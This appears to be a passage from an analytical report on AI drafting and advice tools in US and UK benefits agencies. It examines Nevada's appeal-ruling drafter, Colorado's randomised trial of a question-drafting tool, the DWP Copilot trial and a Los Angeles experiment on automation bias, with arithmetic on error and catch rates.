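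The 90% figure does not distinguish wrongful denials from wrongful approvals, so all ten errors in a hundred could be wrongful denials. A ruling can also reach the right outcome but include a false statement or the wrong statute in its reasons, which matters if either side goes to court. Sewell said he wanted accuracy because eligible people should get their benefits and because the rulings could end up before a judge.

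### How many wrong rulings would remain

The department's main answer to all these worries is the referee's review. How much it helps depends on the catch rate. The expected number of wrong rulings that go out is

N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of drafts, e is the share of drafts that are wrong, and c is the catch rate. With 1,000 drafts, 10% of them wrong and half of the errors caught, this gives 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 50 wrong rulings.

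| Catch rate | Wrong drafts corrected | Wrong rulings issued |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 25 | 75 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 95% | 95 | 5 |

These numbers are illustrative. The 10% comes from the contract's agreement target, which does not establish the real error rate. Gizmodo cites a study by Yale and Stanford researchers in which legal research tools with retrieval gave incorrect or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. But those tools used models from 2024 or earlier and answered research questions instead of drafting rulings, so the range is a poor guide to Nevada's tool in 2026. The experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers gives some reason to doubt that the catch rate is close to 100%.

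To estimate how many errors its referees miss, Nevada's department would need someone else to recheck a sample of the signed rulings. The department investigates each disagreement, so it should know how many drafts its referees revise, but that count leaves out the errors they miss. If referees corrected 50 errors in 1,000 drafts, they may have caught every error, or 100 drafts may have been wrong and 50 bad rulings gone out.

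The two rates also affect each other. If Google's engineers halved the error rate to 5% by removing the obvious mistakes, such as wrong statutes, and referees still caught half of the errors, 25 wrong rulings would remain in 1,000. But the remaining mistakes are harder to spot, and a referee who rarely finds one may check less closely. If the catch rate fell to 20%, 40 wrong rulings would remain (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80). Halving the error rate would then reduce wrong rulings by only a fifth, from 50 to 40.

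The formula doesn't count errors that a referee introduces by changing a correct draft. If she does this to 1% of the 900 correct drafts, she adds nine wrong rulings.

Referees also make mistakes when they write rulings alone, so none of this shows that the tool makes things worse. If they get 8% wrong, they issue 80 wrong rulings in 1,000, and a process that leaves 50 is an improvement. If they get 3% wrong, they issue 30, and the tool adds 20. Ignoring errors that referees introduce into correct drafts, the tool reduces wrong rulings when e × (1 − c) is below the referees' own error rate. With 10% of drafts wrong, referees would have to catch more than 70% of the errors for the tool to help if they get 3% wrong on their own, and more than 20% if they get 8% wrong.

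Amy Perez, who led unemployment modernisation work in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should put such tools into use only after establishing that they are at least as good as a human. Nevada's target measures the tool against state workers' opinions of its rulings, which does not show whether it meets that standard. To find out, the department would need independent reviewers to grade rulings produced with and without the tool.

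### The department's case

In 2020 unemployment claims in Nevada rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000. Stanfield argued that the department could not clear the resulting appeals just by hiring more referees, because referees need specialised knowledge of state and federal law. People fell behind on rent and bills while they waited for rulings, so faster rulings help them, provided the rulings are correct.

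Now that the backlog has gone, preparing for the next surge is a better argument for the tool than dealing with the last one. Stanfield said the state did not want to be "caught flat footed again". That is a good reason to have a tested tool ready and referees who know how to use it, but a weaker reason to draft every ruling with AI in an ordinary month, when referees have time to write their own.

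The department also expects more consistent rulings. Two referees can read the same rule differently, so a shared tool could make outcomes depend less on who hears the appeal. But a tool that misreads a rule the same way each time is also consistent, and Robodebt too applied one method to everybody. The award entry lists consistency as "Significantly Improved" without a figure. It also attributes outside confirmation of faster decisions to the Department of Justice, probably a mistake for the Department of Labor, which oversees unemployment insurance.

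Sewell responds to safety concerns by saying that a human reviews everything. The award entry goes further and describes the tool as freeing referees to judge witnesses' credibility and interpret the law. That could happen in long cases, where a referee who no longer has to type out the procedural history has more time to consider who was telling the truth. But the tool also drafts the analysis and proposes the outcome, so it does not leave the difficult part to the referee. A version that drafted only the case history and the relevant law would still save some time and would influence the referee's judgment less.

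### The objections

State senator Skip Daly doubts that referees will remain careful. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," he told The Nevada Independent. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents. He considers Google's platform secure, but worries that reviewers could trust the tool too much and that it may still fabricate information. The state workers' union, AFSCME Local 4041, also raised concerns about fabrication and bias, and said AI should never replace its members' judgment.

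Management pressure could make this worse. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, argues in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that a referee who often rejects drafts will look like a bottleneck in a process designed for speed. He offers no evidence that Nevada treats referees this way, but the department's procedure gives his worry some support, because the department investigates when a referee disagrees with a draft but not when a referee signs one. Referees who think the investigation is about them have a reason to sign. The department could remove that incentive by also investigating a random sample of accepted drafts.

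Applicants do not have to consent before their appeals go through the tool, and Neal argues that the state is contracting away citizens' rights without their knowledge. She is also uneasy about how much government data Google handles. The department told Gizmodo that Google would not have access to personally identifiable information and could not use the data for other purposes. The state will also control the encryption keys.

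Driscoll adds that applicants cannot opt out and that it is unclear whether the department will tell them about the tool. Notice seems the most useful of these demands and the easiest to meet. An applicant who knows that software drafted the ruling has a reason to check each factual statement against what she told the referee. A consent form would be less help to an applicant who needs the money soon, especially if refusing meant a longer wait.

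A fabricated fact in a Nevada appeal ruling can be hard to correct. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the draft falsely says that the warehouse worker never reported the brakes, and the referee signs it, that statement becomes her finding. He can argue in court that it contradicts the hearing record, but the court will not decide afresh what happened. The appeal hearing may be his last real chance to have the facts decided correctly, so an error there is more serious than one in the first decision on his claim.

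Matthew Dahl, who worked on the Yale and Stanford study, told Gizmodo that officials and courts could struggle to trace a mistake in a ruling that a model drafted and a person edited. If the department keeps the original draft, the passages the tool retrieved and the referee's changes, it can check whether a false sentence was in the draft, though not why the model wrote it.

Legislators may force the department to produce some evidence. On 27 August 2026, an interim committee agreed to request a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions by state and local agencies. The legislature will consider it in the session starting 1 February 2027. Neal's previous AI bill failed in 2025, and Assemblywoman Lisa Cole worries that this one could conflict with President Trump's executive order against state AI rules.

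The committee's chair, Edgar Flores, said that lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and could not reach a human during their appeal. Nevada Current does not link those complaints to the drafting tool, and the tool's design still includes a hearing with a referee, so another part of the system may be responsible. Neal wants the state to count the cases in which someone needed a human response and did not get one. She said she will ask for an audit if agencies tell her that everything is fine.

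## Colorado: a randomised trial of drafting help for unemployment caseworkers

Colorado's tool drafts questions for the applicant and the employer, not the ruling. Magesh and colleagues, who built it with the state's labour department, ran a randomised trial in which caseworkers handled claims with and without it. The caseworkers liked the tool, but it did not make them measurably faster or, on average, better at asking questions.

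The project began at the US Department of Labor. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues (2024) announced it in *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Adjudicator Assistance (AIAA)* as a joint effort with Colorado and Stanford's RegLab, a research group that works with public agencies. Amy Perez, who warned about untested tools in the Nevada case, helped to lead it. Zeichner and colleagues explained that one early idea was a model to separate simple claims from those that need more fact-finding. After watching caseworkers work, the team chose instead to help with the fact-finding questions.

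### What the tool drafts

Writing good questions takes a lot of practice, and poor ones can make the applicant wait weeks longer if the caseworker has to write again. The Stanford team hoped that better questions would lead to more accurate decisions, fewer rounds of letters and smaller differences between caseworkers.

The tool consists of two language models. The topic model takes the applicant's account and the employer's reply and lists points to follow up, such as a disagreement between the two or a detail that could decide the claim. One example in the paper is an "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The caseworker selects topics from the list and can type her own instructions, for instance to limit the number of questions. The question model then drafts the questions, each in its own text box. The caseworker can edit or delete them and add others. She can also decide that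 the file already contains enough to settle the claim.

For the warehouse worker who quit over his forklift's brakes, the topic model might list "reports of faulty brakes" and "employer's response to safety concerns". If the caseworker selects both, the question model might generate questions for the worker about when he first reported the brakes, to whom, and what happened next.

A false statement in a draft question is less dangerous than one in a Nevada ruling, because the worker can correct it in his answer. A missing topic is more serious, because the caseworker may never ask about the brakes.

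### Training on experienced caseworkers' questions

To train the question model, the team needed examples with three parts: a claim, an instruction and a good set of questions. Colorado's records held claims and questions but no instructions, because the caseworkers had written the questions themselves. The team therefore worked backwards:

1. It selected claims handled by caseworkers whom managers had identified as among the most experienced.
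2. It gave each claim and its questions to larger language models, which wrote an instruction that could have produced those questions, such as to ask about an incident with a manager on a certain date.
3. Another pass through a large model improved the grammar and precision of the old questions while keeping their content.
4. The team then trained a small model on 46,000 of these examples to produce the questions from the claim and the instruction.

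It trained the topic model in much the same way. Large models listed the topics of the old questions, people corrected the lists, and a small model learned to predict the topics from the claim alone.

The small model in both cases was Meta's Llama 3 8B. The "8B" refers to its roughly eight billion adjustable values, a small number for a language model. Its weights are open, so an agency can download the model and run it on computers it controls. This mattered because the agencies required all claim data to stay inside Colorado's secure system, which ruled out the more capable models that companies offer only through their own servers. Magesh and colleagues wanted to test something a benefits agency could realistically use, even if a hosted model would have drafted better questions.

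The model learned to imitate the work of experienced caseworkers, who already ask good questions, so it should help them least. If they all tend to overlook the same issue, the model has probably learned to leave it out too.

### How the trial worked

Eight caseworkers each received ten old claims a week and wrote the follow-up questionnaires they would have sent. The team randomly assigned each caseworker to start with or without the tool and had them switch every week. The trial lasted at least five weeks, with an extension for those who could continue.

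This is a crossover design, which suits a small group whose members differ a lot in skill. If four caseworkers had used the tool throughout and the other four had never used it, one or two especially good question writers could have decided the result. In a crossover, each caseworker works under both conditions, so a skilled one raises the quality of both.

The team drew 200 claims from 94,279 issues in which the employee had quit. It balanced the sample by applicants' race, ethnicity, gender, preferred language and other characteristics, and excluded claims that any of the eight caseworkers had originally handled. Four caseworkers worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. One caseworker left partway through after a promotion, so the trial produced 788 questionnaires instead of 800.

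Six reviewers from the department's quality team and senior management then compared questionnaires in pairs. They saw the claim and rated which questionnaire would be better to send to a real recipient, on a five-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. They did not know who or what had written either version. If a caseworker had decided not to follow up, the reviewers compared that decision with the alternative.

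They made 1,598 comparisons among four kinds of questionnaire: those written in the trial with the tool, those written in the trial without it, the model's unedited drafts, and those the department had sent when the claims were new. The last two kinds show what the team would have concluded from a weaker test.

The department paid for this in staff time, since the caseworkers generally came from the group deciding live claims.

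### Time, length and quality

The caseworkers finished a questionnaire 4 seconds sooner on average with the tool than without it (p = 0.8). If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 80% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the tool saves time.

With the tool, caseworkers completed somewhat more claims very quickly (p = 0.1), a small shift that the average does not show, but these claims took little time anyway. Caseworkers said the tool helped them confirm that an easy claim needed little work. In complicated claims, they used the time saved on typing to edit the draft so that it focused on the facts that mattered.

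Ho and colleagues describe a similar result in Connecticut, where older, rule-based software prepared SNAP renewals for caseworkers. The software mostly saved time on the simplest cases, and the average time to a decision rose. Officials thought poorly trained staff mistrusted the software and repeated its work. The time to a decision also depends on how fast applicants reply, so the software may not have caused the increase.

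Colorado's tool made follow-up questionnaires longer, with an average of 4.3 questions compared with 3.8 without it (p = 0.002). Caseworkers followed up in 87% of claims both with and without the tool, so there was no sign that easier drafting led them to send unnecessary questionnaires. The extra questions give applicants more to answer, which benefits them only if it prevents another round of letters.

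The reviewers had no clear preference between questionnaires written with and without the tool (p = 0.37, from 750 comparisons). A trial with eight caseworkers could miss a small gain or loss in quality, but the result makes a large average gain unlikely for caseworkers like these.

### The two caseworkers who gained

In a survey, two caseworkers said that the tool often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it (p = 0.01), and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires written with its help (p < 0.001, from 96 comparisons). Reviewers rated these two caseworkers' questionnaires well below their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. The tool made no noticeable difference for the five others in this analysis, who said that it helped rarely or sometimes.

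This is the most encouraging result in the trial. If the tool raises weaker questionnaires to the usual standard without affecting the good ones, applicants benefit even though the average barely changes.

But the result is based on only two caseworkers. The 96 comparisons make it unlikely that reviewers were guessing, but they don't show how other caseworkers who write weak questions would respond. Chance may also have exaggerated the effect. If the two happened to write some unusually poor questionnaires in their weeks without the tool, they would look further behind than they were, and their improvement would look larger.

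Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may help less experienced caseworkers. That is plausible, but they grouped caseworkers by survey answers, not by years in the job. The two who gained may have been newer, or they may have been experienced but weak at this task. An agency that wants to use the tool to train recruits would need to test it on recruits.

### Did caseworkers rely on the drafts too much?

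The system recorded both the model's draft and the version each caseworker submitted. Caseworkers left the draft unchanged 22% of the time, discarded it almost completely 1% of the time, and edited it the rest of the time. Reviewers preferred the edited questionnaires to the model's unedited drafts (p < 0.001, from 202 comparisons).

Magesh and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of either automation bias or its opposite, underreliance. The records show that caseworkers were paying attention. But the amount of editing does not measure the errors they missed, and neither does a count of the drafts that Nevada's referees revise. To measure how often caseworkers follow a bad draft, researchers need drafts already known to be bad, and the Colorado trial did not deliberately include any.

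Recording what caseworkers did with the drafts was still a strength of the Colorado trial, because it let the team show that caseworkers had used the tool. In 1989 the US tax agency, the IRS, piloted software that prompted its telephone staff with questions to ask taxpayers. According to Ho and colleagues, early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but government auditors found that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund the project further without more testing.

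### Why the model beat the old questionnaires but did not help

The reviewers' other comparisons seem to contradict the finding that the tool brought no average gain.

| Comparison | Number | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Trial questionnaires with the tool vs without it | 750 | No clear difference (p = 0.37) |
| Model's unedited drafts vs old questionnaires | 90 | Model 54%, old 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
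| Trial questionnaires without the tool vs old questionnaires | 105 | Trial 56%, old 26% (p = 0.001) |
| Trial questionnaires with the tool vs model's unedited drafts | 202 | With the tool (p < 0.001) |

The model's unedited drafts did better than the questionnaires that Colorado had actually sent to applicants. Caseworkers working without the tool also did better than those questionnaires, and reviewers preferred their work to the model's unedited drafts. This may explain why the tool did not help caseworkers.

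Suppose the department had skipped the control condition, given everyone the tool and compared the new questionnaires with the old ones. To put invented numbers on it, say that the old questionnaires score 60 out of 100 for quality and that trial participants score 75 both with and without the tool. The before-and-after change is then made up of two parts:

(with tool − old) = (with tool − without tool) + (without tool − old)

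15 = 0 + 15

If the department had only compared the results with past records, it would have reported a gain of 15 points and credited the tool, although caseworkers in the same trial achieved the same gain without it. Such a comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from other causes of the gain. Even a million old questionnaires would only have made the estimate of the combined effect more precise.

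Magesh and colleagues describe the model as significantly better than the old questionnaires. That is too strong, because the p value was 0.1 and researchers usually require one below 0.05. The evidence that unaided participants beat the old questionnaires is much firmer.

### Why the unaided caseworkers did so well

Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations, and the trial cannot tell them apart.

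The participants may have been better than the average caseworker. The department chose them by interest, availability and managers' judgment, and managers would probably not pick struggling caseworkers for a prominent research project. If this is the explanation, the trial understates how much the tool would help an ordinary caseworker. The gain for the two weaker participants fits this account.

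The working conditions in the trial may have helped caseworkers. No applicants were waiting behind the test claims, so caseworkers had time to think, and the trial software showed the relevant information about each claim on one screen. If the extra time helped, the tool might be more valuable in a backlog, when people are too rushed to write good questions. But rushed caseworkers also have less time to edit, and reviewers thought the model's unedited drafts were worse than the edited ones. If the screen made the difference, the department could get much of the improvement without a language model, by redesigning its case software.

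Or the participants may have taken more care because they knew that researchers would examine their work (the Hawthorne effect). This would have raised quality in both conditions, and it would probably fade once caseworkers went back to their normal routine. The tool might then look more useful than it did in the trial, because caseworkers would write weaker questions without it. But they might also check its drafts less carefully.

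All three could be true. Magesh and colleagues write that the model performs about as well as an experienced caseworker under ideal conditions, and would therefore probably improve quality in practice. The first claim conflicts with their finding that reviewers preferred the unaided participants' work to the model's. The second may well be right for a department with many new recruits and little time to train them during a surge, but nobody has tested the tool in such a department.

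They also suggest using the model earlier, while the applicant is still filling in the form, to point out missing information. This could save a round of letters. Caseworkers would no longer edit the model's output, so the relevant test is the one that compared its unedited drafts with the old questionnaires. That test had 90 comparisons and a p value of 0.1.

### What the caseworkers thought of it

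All eight caseworkers called the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly, and the other two said sometimes. Five rated the draft questions very good or excellent, and none rated them poor. All eight said the drafts needed editing.

The caseworkers were less positive about whether the tool saved time than about its usefulness. Half thought that it saved time in preparing questionnaires. One called it "a great timesaver", while another liked it but doubted that it saved much time. The measured times supported that doubt, at least for the group as a whole.

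The department could have adopted the tool based on this survey, and the comparison with old questionnaires would have supported the decision. Only the comparison with the control group gave evidence against it. People can like a tool that does not improve their work, perhaps because editing a draft feels easier than starting with an empty page. That has some value for staff who do the job all day, but it does not get an applicant a faster or better decision. Magesh and colleagues cite a more worrying randomised trial from software engineering, which found that programmers with AI help wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

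### The UK welfare department's Copilot trial

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a much larger trial between October 2024 and March 2025, giving 3,549 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. They used it mostly to summarise documents and meetings, draft emails and search for information. These employees all worked in central offices, and Jobcentre staff, who deal with applicants directly, had no access.

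DWP (2026) estimated that Copilot saved its users 19 minutes a day. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 employees without a licence, and adjusted for differences such as grade, age and type of work. This was more careful than earlier evaluations in the British government. For example, a trial with 20,000 civil servants produced an estimate of 26 minutes a day from users' own reports, with no comparison group.

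The 19-minute figure was still self-reported. In Colorado, where the software timed the work, half of the caseworkers believed they had saved time, but the average showed no saving. DWP's users also had a reason to overstate the saving. They answered the survey in February, their licences were due to expire at the end of March, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping them. DWP acknowledges that this may have influenced their answers.

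DWP gave out the licences first come, first served to employees who volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, rather than at random. The users were therefore much keener on AI than the comparison group. DWP also had no earlier measurements to check whether the two groups spent the same amount of time on these tasks before the trial.

DWP's estimated saving is 10 minutes with no adjustment and 11 after adjusting for grade, age, job and health. It rises to the headline figure of 19 when DWP also adjusts for interest in AI, so almost half of that figure depends on one survey question. DWP attributes the rise to enthusiasts spending longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving in a simple comparison. This may be true, but users reported their original interest after months with Copilot, and a good experience could have changed how they remembered it. If DWP had allocated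 licences at random among the employees who wanted one, enthusiasm would have been similar in both groups and the adjustment would hardly have mattered.

The 19 minutes are an average across eight kinds of task, not the total saved in a working day. DWP's estimates for these tasks ranged from 9 minutes a day for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information, and they add up to 155 minutes. That sum is hard to believe when only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day, so the data do not provide a reliable daily total.

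DWP's evidence on quality is weaker still. Copilot users rated their satisfaction with their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than non-users did, and 73% of users said that Copilot had improved their work. Unlike in Colorado, no reviewers compared documents written with and without the tool.

Copilot may still save time. It is used for different work from Colorado's tool, and writing a routine email probably takes less checking than questioning someone about why they lost their job. But DWP's method would have made Colorado's tool look successful too, because it relies on the kind of evidence that was favourable in Colorado.

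### An award for the evaluation

In 2026 the Colorado project won a prize for AI pilots from the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI in government. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, the project stood out for its commitment to evidence, including the randomised trial and the decision to publish its results. The team deserves credit for this, because it had built the tool itself and could have published only the survey and the comparison with old questionnaires.

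Some of the publicity overstates the trial's results. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that helped to fund the project, refers in *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims* to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions in Colorado" and says that the published evidence gives other states a reason to trust it. That evidence is a saving of 4 seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance, and the trial did not measure how long decisions took. Stanford RegLab's *Arnold Ventures Features RegLab's Work in Colorado* (2026) more carefully describes the tool as a pilot that supports caseworkers, and quotes Daniel Ho, the group's director, on the need for evaluation to tell useful tools from "AI snake oil".

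### How far the results apply

The eight caseworkers were relatively experienced, and the department did not choose them at random. The results may not apply to recruits, to caseworkers with a backlog or to other states. The sample also included only claims in which the employee had quit. When an employer has fired someone for misconduct, the caseworker must ask about different things, such as warnings and workplace rules.

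The trial used Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and much stronger open models have appeared since. A newer model would probably draft questions that need less editing, so the 4-second result is not a reliable forecast for a tool built today. Caseworkers would still have to read the claim to judge whether the questions fit it.

The trial's most important limit is that it used old claims, so the new questionnaires were never sent and no applicant or employer answered them. Reviewers could judge which questions looked better, but not which would have brought out the decisive fact or avoided another letter. The trial therefore could not measure whether the tool led to fewer rounds of questions or more accurate decisions, as the team had hoped. Magesh and colleagues propose that future studies track the number of rounds, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals, which would require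 using the tool on live claims.

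## The Los Angeles experiment on wrong suggestions

Gosciak and colleagues ran an experiment to measure how often caseworkers follow a mistake. The Colorado trial could not measure this because it included no deliberately bad drafts. They gave caseworkers at nonprofits a test on food assistance rules and showed most of them a suggested answer to each question, as if from a chatbot. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

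These caseworkers advise clients on benefits but do not decide claims. A client might ask whether she has to report a cash gift from a relative as income. Caseworkers may each cover a dozen or more programmes, so they can't be experts in all of them. The chatbot that inspired the experiment answers questions like this one and does not draft any part of a decision.

### Building the test

The team first produced 770 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. It wanted realistic questions that people get wrong, so it started from mistakes that agencies had made:

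1. It took federal audit data on SNAP cases from 2017 to 2022 and picked out common errors by agency staff, such as misapplied deductions for housing costs.
2. For each type of error, OpenAI's GPT-4 model wrote five questions about a client's situation.
3. People who had worked as SNAP auditors in two states revised the questions and judged which were suitable. Where the model had written poor questions, they wrote better examples for it to imitate.
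4. Two auditors independently confirmed each answer.

Every question comes with a short profile of the client that includes details such as her age, citizenship and disability status. In 25 of the 770 questions, the right answer depends on the profile. For example, a client over 60 can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability cannot.

The experiment used 89 of the questions. The team generated suggestions by running two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on each question many times. Auditors and researchers then chose the most helpful correct answer and, if there was one, the most plausible wrong answer. This gave them wrong suggestions for 35 questions. These were real model mistakes, but the team had picked the most convincing ones, so an average chatbot mistake might mislead fewer people.

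### How the experiment worked

Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers with about four years' experience on average each answered 45 questions. The team randomly assigned 31 of them to a control group that saw no suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, and the team set the accuracy of each person's chatbot somewhere between 53% (21 wrong suggestions) and 100% (none). The team asked everyone not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help.

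Setting the accuracy by hand lets the experiment estimate how caseworkers would do with chatbots at many levels of accuracy. Its results therefore stay useful longer than those from a test of one chatbot, which go out of date when the next model appears.

More than half of the 94 caseworkers had a chatbot that gave at most two wrong suggestions. Of the 4,230 suggestions that caseworkers saw, only 583 were wrong. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about wrong suggestions than its size implies.

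### What right and wrong suggestions did

Caseworkers in the control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) scored 57%. Scores rose to 73% with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate, and to 76% with the most accurate ones (96% to 100%).

Even a poor chatbot raised the average score, but on some questions a suggestion made caseworkers do worse. To find these, Gosciak and colleagues grouped the 35 questions that had a wrong suggestion by how well the control group had answered them.

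| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% correct | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

If 100 caseworkers answer an easy question on their own, about 75 get it right. If they first see a wrong suggestion from the chatbot, only about 30 do. The other 45 knew enough to answer correctly but got it wrong because of the chatbot, an effect called automation bias. On a hard question, only 22 would be right on their own, so a wrong suggestion reduces the number of correct answers by just nine, while a correct one increases it by 45.

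Carelessness does not explain the drop on easy questions. Midway through the test, the team included an item instructing participants to choose an obviously wrong option, and 37% failed it. Wrong suggestions misled those who passed at least as badly. These participants got 78.7% of the easy questions right without a suggestion and 23.9% with a wrong one.

The experiment does not show why caseworkers followed the wrong suggestions. The suggestion appeared with the question, so it may have anchored them before they had formed a view. Or they may have had the right answer and dropped it because they assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have had to record each caseworker's own answer before showing her the suggestion.

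The suggestions also saved no time. Caseworkers typically took 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without.

### Caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad

After the test, caseworkers estimated what share of their chatbot's suggestions had been correct. The correlation between their estimates and the actual shares was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because many caseworkers had nearly perfect chatbots, the correlation would have been low even if they had some ability to judge. But 26 of them had a chatbot that got at least a quarter of the questions wrong, and a result this close to zero suggests that they hardly noticed the errors.

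Caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots at similar rates. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept a suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones. Years of experience made little difference to the scores.

A very simple rule reproduces most of the results. Suppose a caseworker accepts 60% of suggestions at random and answers the remaining questions from her own knowledge. If u is the share she gets right unaided, her accuracy is

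- 0.6 + 0.4u when the suggestion is correct
- 0.4u when the suggestion is wrong

On easy questions u is 0.75, which gives 90% with a correct suggestion and 30% with a wrong one.

| Questions | Correct suggestion: rule | Correct suggestion: actual | Wrong suggestion: rule | Wrong suggestion: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 85.4% | 30% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 82% | 79.1% | 22% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 69% | 67.7% | 9% | 13.2% |

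All six predictions are within five percentage points of the observed results. The 60% was chosen to fit the data, and real caseworkers surely don't accept suggestions at random. Still, the fit gives no sign that they accepted correct suggestions more readily than wrong ones. A single acceptance rate also explains why wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Caseworkers would have answered more of those correctly on their own, so wrong suggestions could spoil more right answers even if caseworkers trusted the chatbot no more than on hard questions.

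### How accurate a chatbot has to be

These figures make it possible to work out when suggestions stop doing net harm. If p is the share of suggestions that are correct, the average change in a caseworker's accuracy is

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

The gain is what a correct suggestion adds to her unaided accuracy, and the loss is what a wrong one takes away. The two cancel out when

p = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

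On easy questions, wrong suggestions lower accuracy by 45.3 points (from 75% to 29.7%), and correct ones raise it by 10.4 points (from 75% to 85.4%). Suggestions therefore help on balance only if more than about 81% of them are correct (45.3 ÷ 55.7). The threshold is 56% for medium questions. It is 17% for hard questions, where wrong suggestions lower accuracy by 9.2 points and correct ones raise it by 45.3.

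These percentages are close to the caseworkers' own accuracy on the same questions (75%, 22% and 54%). Under the 60% rule the two would be identical, because the loss is then 0.6u and the gain 0.6(1 − u). Roughly speaking, a chatbot helps on the questions where it is more accurate than the person using it. An agency can't determine this from a single accuracy figure for the whole tool, because the same tool may help with unusual cases and do harm in routine ones.

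The 81% threshold is rough because it is based on only four easy questions, and the 10-point gain on those questions was not statistically significant. If the true gain is zero, only a perfect chatbot would break even, while a gain of about 23 points, the top of the plausible range, would lower the threshold to about 66%. The threshold is near 90% when estimated from all 89 questions, 31 of them easy.

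The 81% figure may also be too high. Gosciak and colleagues labelled questions as easy if the control group did well on them, then used the same answers to measure the loss. Some questions will have looked easy only because a few people guessed right. The true unaided accuracy on these questions is then below 75%, and the true loss is smaller.

The same problem affects the hard questions in the other direction, but the conclusion about them is less sensitive to it. If caseworkers could really answer 30% of them unaided instead of 22.4%, the break-even accuracy would still be only 31%.

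A chatbot that is 80% accurate overall is likely to be more accurate than that on easy questions. The team had usable wrong suggestions for 4 of the 31 easy questions and 20 of the 30 hard ones, probably largely because the models made fewer mistakes on the easy ones. So net harm on easy questions may be uncommon, even though each wrong suggestion on them is very likely to mislead someone.

The break-even accuracy is much lower for the test as a whole. The straight line that Gosciak and colleagues fitted to the caseworkers' scores meets the control group's score at a chatbot accuracy of about 48%, just below the lowest level they tested.

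### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers with perfect or nearly perfect chatbots scored 76%, though accepting every suggestion from a perfect chatbot would have earned 100%. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct got 65% right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' scores start to fall behind the chatbot's when the chatbot is around 80% accurate, and the gap is widest for the best chatbots.

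Some of this would happen even if caseworkers treated all chatbots alike. Under the 60% rule, ten extra points of chatbot accuracy add only six points to a caseworker's score. The rule predicts scores of 57%, 72% and 78% for the three groups of chatbots, and the actual scores were 57%, 73% and 76%. Scores rose about half as much from the middle group to the best as the rule predicts, but the middle group had only 17 caseworkers, so chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence that caseworkers ignore a lot of good advice is therefore strong, but it is much less clear that their scores level off.

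Gosciak and colleagues conclude that, as chatbots improve, ignoring correct suggestions is a much larger problem than following wrong ones. The arithmetic supports this. If a caseworker would get 49 of 100 questions right unaided, a chatbot gets 85 right, and their mistakes are independent, then under the 60% rule she misses about 17 right answers by ignoring correct suggestions and loses about four by accepting wrong ones.

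But accepting a wrong suggestion is worse than ignoring a correct one. If a caseworker ignores a correct suggestion, her client gets the same wrong answer he would have got without the chatbot, whereas if she accepts a wrong one, the chatbot has made him worse off. An organisation that introduces a tool is responsible for the harm it adds, even if the tool does more good than harm overall.

Encouraging caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would also increase that harm. If the caseworker in this example accepted 90% of suggestions, her score would rise from about 71% to 81%, but she would lose nearly seven right answers to wrong suggestions instead of four. Helping her tell which suggestions are right would be better, and the team is now studying whether quotations from policy documents do that.

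### The real chatbot in daily use

Nava, a company that builds software for public services, developed the chatbot that the experiment was based on. The chatbot gives a written answer with direct quotations from its sources, and caseworkers can use it while on the phone with a client, according to Nava Labs' *Assistive Chatbot*. The suggestions in the experiment had no quotations, so users of the real chatbot have more to check an answer against.

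Gosciak and colleagues tested this chatbot on their 89 questions. It got 85% right in multiple-choice form but only 76% when they rewrote the questions without answer options. Many of the wrong responses focused on minor details and didn't answer the question. The 76% figure is the better guide to daily use, because clients' questions don't come with four possible answers. According to the line fitted to the experiment's results, a chatbot with 85% accuracy would raise caseworkers' scores by about 21 points, and one with 76% by about 16.

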